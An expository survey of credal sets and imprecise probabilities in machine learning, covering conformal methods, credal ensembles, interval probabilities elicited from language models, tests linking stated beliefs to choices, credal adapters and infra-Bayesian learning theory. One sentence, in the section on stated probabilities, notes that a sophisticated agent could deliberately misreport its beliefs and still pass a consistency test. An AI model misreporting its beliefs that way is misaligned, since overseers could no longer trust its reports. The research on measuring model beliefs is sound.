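*Conformal prediction* bases the set's width on the classifier's past errors. Suppose the designer holds back 99 cases for which the true distribution over classes is known, measures the distance between the predicted and true distributions in each, and takes the 90th smallest distance as a radius. For a new case, the classifier outputs every distribution within this radius of its prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, the set contains the true distribution with at least 90 percent probability. Hofman and colleagues cite a 2024 method that gives credal sets a guarantee of this kind.

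The guarantee holds only on average over cases. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested four conformal methods of the more common kind, which output sets of classes instead of sets of distributions. On microscope images that several experts had labelled, all four methods achieved their target of 90 percent coverage on average. But the classes in the set accounted for at least 90 percent of the experts' votes on only 74 to 79 percent of the images.

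The method in *Credal Bayesian deep learning* comes closest to using a real set of priors. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as pairing each prior in a set with each likelihood in another set. Each pair gives a posterior over the network's weights, and each posterior gives a prediction. Each posterior can therefore be updated on new labelled images, unlike the outputs of a credal wrapper.

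However, exact posteriors over millions of weights are infeasible to compute, and approximating them takes a lot of computation, as Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) point out in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*. It is also hard to tell what a prior over weights implies about cats and dogs, so choosing a set of priors that represents someone's ignorance about images is harder than choosing one for a coin.

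Caprio and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation: it takes the convex hull of several networks with different random seeds. They assume that the process that generated the data lies inside the corresponding set of likelihoods. If it does, the true distribution for a new image also lies inside the predicted set. But varying the random seed doesn't make the assumption likely to hold, so it needs testing.

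### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since nobody can observe a classifier's ignorance directly, most studies test whether its sets are wider for unfamiliar images. They usually measure a set's width as the gap between the highest and lowest *entropy* among its distributions. Entropy is higher when a distribution spreads its probability more evenly. For the box in the cat example, it ranges from 1.30 to 1.58 bits, a gap of 0.29 when calculated from the unrounded values. Studies then report the percentage of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the unfamiliar image has the larger gap, where guessing would give 50%.

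Wang and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the networks on photographs of scenes from Places365 and of objects from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and compared the results with those of earlier methods.

| Method | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Relative likelihood | 91.8 | 91.6 |
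| Credal deep ensembles | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 92.7 | 92.5 |

The sets help, but the differences are small. The method closest to a set of priors does worst. Wang and colleagues' networks scored 91.6 on CIFAR-100 as an ordinary ensemble, without a credal set, so about half of their improvement over an ordinary ensemble comes from the training. With five networks instead of 20, their method scores 91.6 and 91.4.

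They also found that the box does better than the convex hull, by 0.2 to 0.4 points with 20 networks. The box contains distributions that no weighted average of the networks' predictions can produce. Adding them raises the score because it widens the sets for unfamiliar images more than those for familiar ones. A better score on this test therefore doesn't prove that the set more accurately represents which distributions are plausible.

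A more realistic test used tissue images from hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the training data. Each classifier could decline to answer on the images with the highest uncertainty. Wang and colleagues' method became more accurate on the remaining images as it declined more. Credal deep ensembles became less accurate, so on this test their predictions tended to be more accurate where their sets of probabilities were wider.

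In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Relative likelihood and ordinary ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, but a single network was hard to beat at deciding which familiar images to leave unanswered. For both tasks, the best methods included some that use credal sets and some that use second-order distributions. For leaving images unanswered, they suggest that how the ensemble is built matters more than which of the two it uses.

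Most of the computation comes from using several networks. Wang and colleagues took between 6,260 and 6,760 seconds to train five networks on one graphics processor, depending on the method. Decalibration needs only the one network the user already has. It detected unfamiliar images slightly less well than the ensembles, but it also works with large models that a user could not retrain, such as CLIP, which matches images with text.

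### Does the set contain the true distribution?

A more direct test is *coverage*, the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution over classes. A classifier that always outputs the set of all distributions has full coverage, so studies also report *efficiency*, which is one minus the average width of the probability intervals. For the cat photograph, the widths are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the efficiency is 0.73.

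Hofman and colleagues tested decalibration on CIFAR-10 images. They trained on ordinary single labels and used the votes of many annotators as the true distribution when testing. At the same efficiency, decalibration had higher coverage than the credal wrapper, interval networks and credal Bayesian networks. It beat relative likelihood when the target was high coverage and matched it at medium coverage. On a set of sentence pairs, it did no better than the best alternatives. A user can reach almost any coverage by changing α, while most of the ensemble methods can reach only a limited range. But the user needs annotators' votes to know which α gives the coverage they want.

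The votes are also a noisy measure of the true distribution. The CIFAR-10 images have about 50 votes each. Suppose 70 percent of all possible annotators would call an image a cat, and a classifier gives the interval from 0.65 to 0.75. The share among 50 annotators would fall outside this interval by chance about 44 percent of the time, so the test would often count a correct set as a failure. And when all 50 annotators agree, the observed share is exactly 1, which a network can approach but never output. Most datasets have no repeated votes.

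Tests of calibration avoid this problem because they need only one label per input. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 percent of the images it gives a 0.7 chance of being a cat are cats. The true distribution is always calibrated, so a test can check whether any weighted average of the set's members, possibly with different weights for different images, is calibrated. If none is, the set must be missing the true distribution for some images. Hofman and colleagues cite recent work on such tests, and Caprio and colleagues recommend a related test for checking their assumption.

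Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because a classifier can pass with sets that never contain the true probability. Suppose the true probability of a cat is 0.05 for half of all images and 0.95 for the other half. Half of all images then show cats, so a forecast of 0.5 for every image is calibrated, and a classifier that gives every image the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would pass.

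### Labels that leave probabilities open

If training on a single label per image doesn't teach a network to keep a set of probabilities, a designer could make the labels themselves imprecise. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) does this by keeping only the share of votes for the most popular class. If 35 of 50 annotators say cat, 10 say dog and 5 say fox, the label becomes the set of all distributions that give cat a probability of at least 0.7. This is an ε-contamination class with ε = 0.3 and a base distribution that puts all its probability on cat.

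The network has two outputs that share most of their layers. One learns to minimise its loss under the worst distribution in the label set, which puts the free 0.3 on the class to which that output gives the lowest probability. The other learns to minimise its loss under the best distribution, which puts the free 0.3 on the class to which it gives the highest probability. The predicted credal set consists of the two outputs and all their weighted averages.

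In their test with CIFAR-10 annotators, Wang and Chau's network classified 87.0 percent of images correctly, the same as an ensemble of five networks. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an average gap of 2.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the ensemble. The two were about equally good at identifying images they were likely to misclassify. The network's advantage was larger when another network's predictions replaced the annotators. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 77.2 percent, compared with 72.7 for the ensemble. But in a test with artificially softened labels on the same images, the ensemble was more accurate, at 80.3 percent to 79.3.

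These are good results for a method that runs a single network, but they concern only the average of the two outputs and the distance between them. They don't show whether the set contains the true distribution, as Wang and Chau acknowledge. For the image with 35 votes for cat, a perfect fit would make the cautious output (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and the optimistic output (1, 0, 0). Every distribution between them gives dog and fox the same probability, so the set excludes the annotators' own distribution of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

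The width of the label set also does not measure how much evidence there is. If 3.5 million out of 5 million annotators said cat, the set would be just as wide as with 35 out of 50. A single annotator who says cat produces a label with no width. This is not an error in Wang and Chau's method, because they present the uncertainty in their sets as an addition to the uncertainty from having little data. But the set represents disagreement among annotators, which may come from ambiguous pictures, so someone who wants to represent ignorance still needs another source of width.

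### Testing the width against known ignorance

Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, tested the width as an uncertainty score on simulated landscapes where they knew the probability of each rock type at every location. They simulated drilling surveys of these landscapes and trained an ensemble of simple classifiers on each survey, giving each classifier a different random resample of the data. To measure how uncertain the prediction at each location was, they redrew the rock types at the same drill holes 80 times and retrained the classifier each time. A good uncertainty score should be highest where these 80 predictions differ most.

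With two classes and five ensemble members, the average interval width had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the correct answer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The standard score for averaged ensembles had a correlation of about 0.45. The width therefore carries some information about what the survey leaves open. The entropy gap, computed from the same sets, had a correlation of −0.02.

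This happens because the entropy gap depends on where an interval lies. The intervals from 0.45 to 0.65 and from 0.05 to 0.25 are equally wide, but their entropy gaps are 0.07 and 0.52 bits. The problem diminishes with more classes. With 20 classes the correlation was 0.50, but the width of the same sets did much better there too. The results of comparisons that use the entropy gap, such as Wang and colleagues', may therefore depend as much on that measure as on the sets.

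The width outperformed the standard score for ensembles of up to five members. This advantage disappeared at around ten members, and the standard score was better at 40. Reducing the survey from 500 samples to 100 did not increase the width's advantage. Real rock samples from South Australia showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. These results weaken the usual argument for credal classifiers, that sets help when data are scarce. In this study, sets helped when the ensemble was small, perhaps because the standard score is noisy with few members.

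Jeevankumar and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from the truth on average, which includes errors that all the retrained classifiers share. In one simulated landscape, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the disagreement among the classifiers. The two measures diverged mostly at the edges of the drilled areas. For example, if no survey has sampled the barren granite next to an ore body, every classifier may extend the ore into the granite. The credal set is then narrow because the classifiers agree, even though they are all wrong about the granite.

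Ensemble members may share weights as well as data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports a finding that large models can implicitly share weights, so that an ensemble behaves like one with far fewer members. Some designs share weights on purpose. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026), all members use the same frozen language model. Adding such members does little to reveal the errors they have in common.

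Defenders of credal classifiers can reply that a set can be useful without representing everything the classifier doesn't know. A geologist choosing the next drilling site needs only a ranking of locations, and for ranking, the width of a small ensemble's set beats the standard score. Training the members on different shares of the data, as Wang and colleagues do, also makes their disagreement reflect more than their random settings. But the members still learn from the same examples and may all miss the granite. Conformal prediction can widen the set to allow for errors that all members share, if those errors occur in the cases held back for checking. If nobody has drilled in the granite, those cases contain no granite, and the guarantee does not apply there.

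## Language models and sets of probabilities

Image classifiers have a credal set only if a designer builds one in. A user can also ask a language model for a set in words, so "holding a set" could mean several things. The model might *state* one by giving lower and upper probabilities when asked. It might *act* as if it had one, for example by consistently preferring bets with known odds in Ellsberg's problem. Or its *activations*, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, might encode several distributions. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a model could give an interval from 0.2 to 0.6 for the probability of rain and then always choose as if the probability were exactly 0.4.

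### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask a model for two numbers for each candidate answer, the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. A program repeats the request until the lower probabilities add up to no more than 1. The gap between the two numbers measures uncertainty about that answer. One minus the sum of the lower probabilities measures uncertainty about the question as a whole. If a question has three candidate answers with lower probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, this score is 0.3, the share of probability not assigned to any particular answer.

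Yang and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task in which they controlled both chance and ignorance. A hidden rule scrambles words, and the model has to work out the rule from examples in the prompt. They also changed each letter of the scrambled words to lower case with probability p. Nobody can predict which letters will change, so a larger p adds chance, while more examples reduce ignorance of the rule. With 80 examples, the widths of GPT-5-mini's intervals hardly changed as p rose from 0 to 0.5, whereas the confidence it gave as a single number fell. When p stayed at 0.25 and the number of examples grew, the intervals narrowed as the model made fewer errors, but the single-number confidence did not improve. In terms of Ellsberg's urn, the width responded to information about the contents rather than to the randomness of the draw.

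Yang and colleagues then asked two larger models 200 real questions from each of three sets. For pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the table gives the percentage in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score, averaged over the three sets. Random scores would give 50%.

| What the prompt asks for | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and a confidence | 79.7 | 69.7 |
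| Four answers, using the confidence in the best | 80.2 | 71.3 |
| Lower and upper probabilities | 80.1 | 74.3 |
| One probability, five times, using the range | 81.6 | 68.1 |

Asking for lower and upper probabilities helped with Gemini, but with GPT-5 it did no better than asking for four answers. The range over five runs was the best score for GPT-5 and the worst for Gemini.

All these questions have one correct answer. Other questions have several, such as which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup (England and Wales hosted it together). Yang and colleagues call such questions "ambiguous", but economists use the word differently when they speak of ambiguity aversion. To detect these questions, Yang and colleagues ask for a single price for a bet on each answer and measure how evenly the prices are spread.

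The widths help rank answers, but this does not show that the intervals are right. Yang and colleagues do not check whether answers with an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 are correct 60 to 80 percent of the time. Training could not have ensured this directly either, because no fixed loss rewards a model for reporting its interval honestly. Also, an interval close to 0 or 1 can't be very wide, so part of the width repeats what a single confidence already shows.

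Asking for more numbers can also make the answers worse. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates. In one example, a model estimated how likely it is that a man described as a keen birdwatcher both drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2 percent when prompted for one number. When prompted for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

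Jhang preregistered 45 tests across six model configurations, and 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum size Jhang had declared of interest, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment on problems with a correct Bayesian answer, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights in the average, instead of ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for them.

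These results concern the accuracy of an average, so they do not contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who use the width. But they show that a prompt can change the belief it is supposed to measure.

### Whether stated probabilities predict choices

A stated interval would be more convincing as a belief if it helped explain the model's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether single stated probabilities do this. A model reads a description of a patient and gives the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and either diagnoses the disease, rules it out or defers. The researchers know whether the patient had the disease, but the model does not.

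Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and the ones it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the others. Its choices then contain information about the disease that the stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if an agent has fixed utilities and acts on the stated probability, even if it chooses partly at random. Among patients with the same stated probability, its choices must be independent of the disease. Such an agent must also shift towards actions that are relatively better for ill patients as the stated probability rises. A researcher who sees only the stated probabilities, choices and outcomes, and doesn't know the agent's utilities, can test only these two conditions.

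Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks, counting GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and with extensive reasoning as two models. Independence failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how large the failure was, they predicted the disease from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with extensive reasoning and 15 percent for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. The choices shifted in the right direction more reliably, with a clear shift in nine combinations and a clear violation in only one.

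The stated probabilities were also often inconsistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues compared each probability with the weighted average of the probabilities the model produced when given one more fact about the patient. The gap between the two was usually larger than for predictors trained on the patient data.

An agent with a credal set would probably fail the independence test too. Suppose its probability of illness ranges from 0.35 to 0.45 for some patients and from 0.1 to 0.7 for others, and it reports the midpoint, 0.4, for all of them. It defers on the patients with the wide interval. If only 30 percent of those patients are ill, compared with 40 percent of the others, then deferral is evidence that a patient is healthy, even though the stated probability is the same. The failures that Yamin and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a set, but they are just as compatible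 with a single belief that the model reports inaccurately.

Repeating the test with stated intervals might help separate these explanations. If the interval includes the information that the single number left out, choices should be independent of the disease among patients with the same interval. Yamin and colleagues asked only for single probabilities, and Yang and colleagues did not run this test on their intervals.

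Even if a model had passed, the result would not have shown much about its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Choosing between known and unknown odds

Yang and colleagues also compared models' intervals with the answers the models chose. The models chose the answer with the highest lower probability more often than the one with the highest upper probability or the highest single probability. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, choosing the answer with the highest lower probability is Γ-maximin.

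This is weak evidence that the models act on a set of probabilities, because a single distribution that ranks the answers in the same order as their lower probabilities would lead to the same choices. To detect a set, a researcher needs a combination of choices that no single distribution can explain, such as the usual pair in Ellsberg's problem.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, follow expected utility. He gave them Ellsberg-style bets and decisions about insurance claims. He assumes that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). If α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it more reliably chooses the option with the highest expected utility. He varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how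 random a model's output is, and found a systematic effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

The study does not show whether either model is averse to ambiguity, because Helzner's formula assumes that the agent has a single distribution. Ellsberg's bets III and IV are bets I (on red) and II (on blue) with yellow added as a winning color, so the difference in expected value is r − b in both pairs. Under the formula, the agent is then as likely to choose III over IV as I over II, so the rates at which it chooses I and IV must add up to 100 percent.

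Suppose a model chooses I in 70 percent of trials and also chooses IV in 70 percent. No values of α, r and b can produce these rates. The formula's closest fit is 50 percent for each, which means that α is 0 or that the model considers red and blue equally likely. A steady preference for known odds would then look like random choice or indifference.

A researcher could instead check whether the two rates add up to much more than 100 percent, but that would not establish ambiguity aversion either. Ellsberg's urn has appeared in textbooks and articles for decades, so a language model may simply reproduce the usual choices. It may also choose whichever option comes first, or have picked up people's habit of avoiding bets that someone could have rigged. A better test would disguise the urn, vary the order of the options, and check whether the preference for known odds fades as the prompt reveals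 more about the urn's contents.

Recovering a whole set of probabilities from choices would be even harder. In Helzner's simulations, a realistic number of choices gave a good estimate of α but little information about beliefs and utilities. He notes that Γ-maximin could replace expected utility in his formula, though some of the computation would be awkward. Levi's theory could not, because it does not give each option a single value.

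### Looking inside the model

Researchers often study a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict something from them, such as whether a statement is true. Yang, Yamin and their colleagues mention probes but do not use them, and neither they nor Helzner looks for a set of probabilities in a model's activations. Their studies therefore do not show whether a model encodes such a set, though other work on the internals of language models may be relevant.

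Yamin and colleagues point out that a probe usually needs labelled examples, so what it finds may partly come from the labels. For a set of probabilities, the right labels are unclear, because nobody knows the lower and upper probabilities that a model ought to hold. Even if a probe found some measure of spread, it might be the spread of a second-order distribution rather than of a set. The evidence for a set would be more convincing if a researcher could alter the activations so that the model's stated intervals widened around the same midpoints and the model became more reluctant to bet on unknown odds.

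### Building a set from several adapters

A designer can avoid these questions by building the set from several versions of a model. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) do this in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* with *adapters*, small sets of added weights that change a model's output while its original weights stay fixed. They train five adapters on the same task, varying the adapter's size, the parts of the network it modifies, the learning rate and the random resample of the training data. Each adapter gives every candidate answer a probability, and the smallest and largest of an answer's five probabilities are its lower and upper probabilities.

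Under interval dominance, the system *commits* to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than every rival's upper probability. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no rival dominates. Here is an invented example with three possible answers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Adapter 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Adapter 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
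| Adapter 4 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Adapter 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Lower probability | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Upper probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The average probability is clearly highest for A, so an ordinary ensemble would answer A. But adapter 5 gives A a probability of only 0.35 and B a probability of 0.60. These are the lower probability of A and the upper probability of B, and because the first is below the second, the system does not commit to A. It rules out C and returns both A and B. Without adapter 5, the lower probability of A would be 0.80, the upper probability of B would be 0.15, and the system would commit to A.

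Interval dominance can fail to select a single answer even when every adapter ranks the same answer first. Suppose one adapter gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, while another gives A 0.40, B 0.30 and C 0.30. Both give A the highest probability, so maximality selects A. Interval dominance does not, because A's lower probability of 0.40 is below B's upper probability of 0.45. Manchingal and colleagues favour interval dominance partly because it needs only the bounds, but with five adapters it is easy to check whether all of them rank the same answer first.

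The rule also ignores how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −κ, and giving no answer is worth 0. If L is the lower probability of an answer, its lowest expected value is L − κ(1 − L), which is at least 0 when L is at least κ/(1 + κ). If a mistake is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, Γ-maximin requires a lower probability of at least 0.9 to give an answer. Manchingal and colleagues also derive this version, and report that their original rule almost always agrees with it when κ is 1.

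For multiple-choice questions, the system compares the probabilities of the first *token*, the unit of text that the model produces at each step. Open-ended answers are harder to compare because adapters may express the same meaning in different words. The system generates the more probable answers and groups two together only if every adapter classifies them as having the same meaning. An adapter's probability for a meaning is the sum of its probabilities for the wordings in that group. The answers that the system did not generate could have any of these meanings, so it adds their total probability to the upper probability of each meaning. This makes the system less likely to commit to an answer when its search is incomplete.

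### When the adapters commit

Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The system committed to an answer on 73 to 91 percent of multiple-choice questions, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were correct. Across all questions, it returned 1.1 to 1.5 options on average, and these included the right one for 89 to 98 percent of questions.

They also replaced the supporting fact in the prompt with a wrong one. The commitment rate fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent, while the committed answers stayed accurate. (They do not explain how the 92 percent fits with the maximum of 91 percent in their overall results.) Commitment should fall in this case, but the system still committed on about two thirds of the questions without the evidence meant to support the answer. That may be reasonable if the models could answer without the fact.

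The effect was much larger when the model had to find an open-ended answer in a passage. On one set of conversational questions, commitment fell from 31–48 percent to 4–8 percent when the researchers gave the model the wrong passage.

Averaging the same five adapters produced much of this benefit. Manchingal and colleagues set a threshold on the average's uncertainty so that, when given the right passage, the average answered as many questions as the credal system did. When given the wrong passage, the average then answered at most 8 percent of questions. They also compared systems built on Gemma, one of the three models, using only the 80 percent of conversational questions on which each system was most certain. The credal system answered 85.0 percent of these correctly, the average 84.5 percent, and the model without adapters 79.5 percent.

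The bounds helped more in recognising corrupted prompts. On trivia questions with a passage, Gemma's lower probability ranked a corrupted prompt as more uncertain than an intact one in 88 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent for the best score from the averaged adapters. With Qwen, however, a standard measure of disagreement between the same adapters did better.

### More adapters, one pretrained model

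Manchingal and colleagues stress that their rule has no threshold to set, but the designer still decides how many adapters to train and how much to vary them. The number of adapters acts partly as a threshold because adding more, like adding networks to an image ensemble, can never narrow the bounds. In the example, adding a sixth adapter that gave A a probability of 0.99, or even a thousand like it, could not restore commitment. If each adapter independently had a 1 percent chance of producing a stray answer that blocked commitment, the chance of at least one such answer would be 5 percent with five adapters and 63 percent with a hundred.

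When Manchingal and colleagues added adapters, the model committed to an answer less often and was more accurate when it did, but the effects levelled off at about four adapters. This suggests that a few more adapters of the same kind would add little, but not that the set covers everything the evidence leaves open. They acknowledge that five adapters represent only a small part of the plausible ways to fine-tune a model, so the bounds tend to be too narrow. When they grouped multiple-choice answers by confidence, the intervals contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups, and most of the misses were in the most confident groups.

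The adapters have one advantage over an ensemble's fixed outputs on a single image. Each adapter can revise its probabilities given new evidence in the prompt, so the set also determines how its probabilities would change with future evidence. But the adapters may all inherit the pretrained model's inconsistent updating and, on the Bayesian account of in-context learning, much of its prior.

Agreement between adapters can therefore come from the training they share. The system built on Gemma committed to an answer on 97 percent of harmful requests and 38 percent of harmless ones. Its committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals, which Manchingal and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. Refusing was right here, but shared training could also produce a shared mistake. If the pretrained model has learned a false claim and nothing in the fine-tuning data corrects it,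 all five adapters may give that claim a probability above 0.9, and the system would then commit to it.

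## Learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of environments

A set of priors may leave out the truth, just as a language model's adapters may all share a false belief. An agent acting in the real world can hardly avoid this problem, because the world is more complicated than any description the agent can compute. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, starts from this problem. Its hypotheses are credal sets that describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

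### Why the true world is missing from the prior

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. The prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. Learning theorists call this case *realisable*. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins shows that the agent's predictions then eventually match the true probabilities, at least for the course of action it is following.

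*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of a series by Brittany Gelb, shows what can happen otherwise. An agent assumes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin with a fixed chance of heads, and starts with a flat prior over that chance. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the run length each time. After the run of 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails, which lowers the probability to about 1/3, and the 64 after that are all heads. The agent's predictions keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

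An agent also cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. This rules out an exact hypothesis about the real world, which contains the agent itself and often other agents at least as complex.

A reader of the essay objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose a black box takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a learner can find out which one the box returns by submitting a network in which every point is connected to every other. The box will return the number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. Kosoy accepted the example but considers such cases contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that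 is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

### A hypothesis about every other bit

Appel and Kosoy introduced the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under their online names, Diffractor and Vanessa. They propose that an agent should try to learn properties of the world that are easy to compute, even if the world as a whole is not. Their example is a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that the agent could never compute.

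When the agent's actions matter, the members of a hypothesis are *environments*, which give the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. A hypothesis is then a closed convex set H of environments. The agent has a prior probability w for each hypothesis and gives a plan π the value

Σ w(H) × (lowest expected reward of π over the environments in H).

The agent therefore averages across hypotheses but assumes the worst within each one. The sum also equals the lowest expected reward over one large credal set, where each member is a mixture, with weights w, of one environment from every hypothesis. So the agent uses Γ-maximin with a set of priors that agree on the weights of the hypotheses but vary in everything the hypotheses leave open.

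Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis that even bits are 0 a probability of 0.01. The other 0.99 goes to a hypothesis under which the even bits are fair coin tosses and the odd bits can again be anything. Before each bit, the agent may bet that it will be 0, which wins 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. For a fair coin this bet has an expected value of −1.5. Now consider the plan of waiting until n even bits in a row have been 0 and then betting on the next even bit. Its value is

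0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 1.5 / 2ⁿ,

which is positive when n is at least 8. After eight zeros, the agent should start to bet. The odd bits make no difference to this calculation, because neither the plan nor the payoff depends on them.

An agent that uses a single distribution has to predict the odd bits too, and this can worsen its predictions of the even ones. Suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under the second, even bits are 0 with probability 0.6 and odd bits are 0 with probability 0.9. If every bit is 0, each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.54 under the second. After 100 pairs, the evidence favours the second by about 2,200 to 1. The agent then gives the next even bit only about a 0.6 probability of being 0, even though all 100 previous even bits were 0.

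The agent with sets declines to bet on odd bits, even after a thousand odd zeros, because both of its hypotheses allow the next odd bit to be 1. But suppose the prior also gives a probability of 0.01, taken from the 0.99, to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. Once enough even zeros have made the coin hypothesis negligible, two hypotheses with equal weight remain. If there is only one odd bit to bet on, the agent still declines, because it would win 1 if every bit is 0 but could lose 4 under the other hypothesis. If there are many, it can bet until it first loses. At worst this plan loses 4, and if every bit is 0 it wins 1 on each bet, so it is worth trying when at least five bets remain. What the agent treats as unknowable therefore depends on which hypotheses its prior contains and on how often it can test them.

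### Regret against a set

The *regret* of a learning agent is the reward it misses by not knowing the truth from the start. With sets, the comparison is to the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Let v(H) be the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under H. Over T rounds, the agent's regret against H is the largest value, over all environments consistent with H, of

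T × v(H) − expected total reward.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) call a class of hypotheses *learnable* if some algorithm keeps its regret over T rounds, against every hypothesis in the class, below a constant times Tᵖ for some p less than 1. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

For example, suppose an agent predicts one bit per round and earns 1 for each correct answer. If it knows only that the even-numbered bits are 0, it can guarantee an average of 1/2, because every odd-numbered bit might be the opposite of what it predicts. An agent that averages 1/2 has no regret against this hypothesis, even if the odd-numbered bits were easy to predict. But several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the hypothesis that every bit is 0, and that hypothesis is true, low regret requires an average close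 to 1. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against the whole class therefore does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

This is a modest standard. Researchers who study hostile environments more often compare an agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because, in some multi-step problems, regret measured that way grows exponentially with the number of steps.

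### An update that keeps to the plan

An agent that conditions every member of a credal set separately may abandon a plan it judged best beforehand. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the *copy* environment, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the *reverse* environment, after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

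| Plan | Copy | Reverse | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The other two plans guarantee no more than 0.25, so the agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads, conditioning does not favour either environment, because heads had probability 1/2 in both. Saying "heads" earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and so does saying "tails". Each answer has a lowest value of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Randomising does not remove the conflict. Beforehand, the best plan is to say "heads" with probability 1/4 when the coin lands heads, but after conditioning, the best probability is 1/2.

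The remedy is to keep two more numbers for each member p of the set. One is p(E), the probability that p gave to the evidence E. The other is b, the expected reward under p from the cases in which E does not occur, given what the agent would have done in them. After seeing E, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

the minimum over p of [p(E) × E_p(reward of a | E) + b].

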